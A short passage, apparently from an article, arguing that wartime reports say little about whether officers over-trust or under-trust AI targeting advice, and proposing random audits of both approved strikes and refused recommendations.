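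Wartime reports are especially poor evidence about algorithm aversion. If an officer wrongly approves a strike, there may be bodies and photographs. But when an officer ignores an AI that has correctly identified a launcher, the launcher may fire a day later from somewhere else, and nobody outside the unit will connect the two events. A few press reports of automation bias therefore cannot show that it is the more common error in war. Nor do the cadets' results show that aversion is more common.

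Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An army could check by investigating a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about. If it examined 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. It would also have to sample the recommendations officers refused and find out how many of those targets were real.
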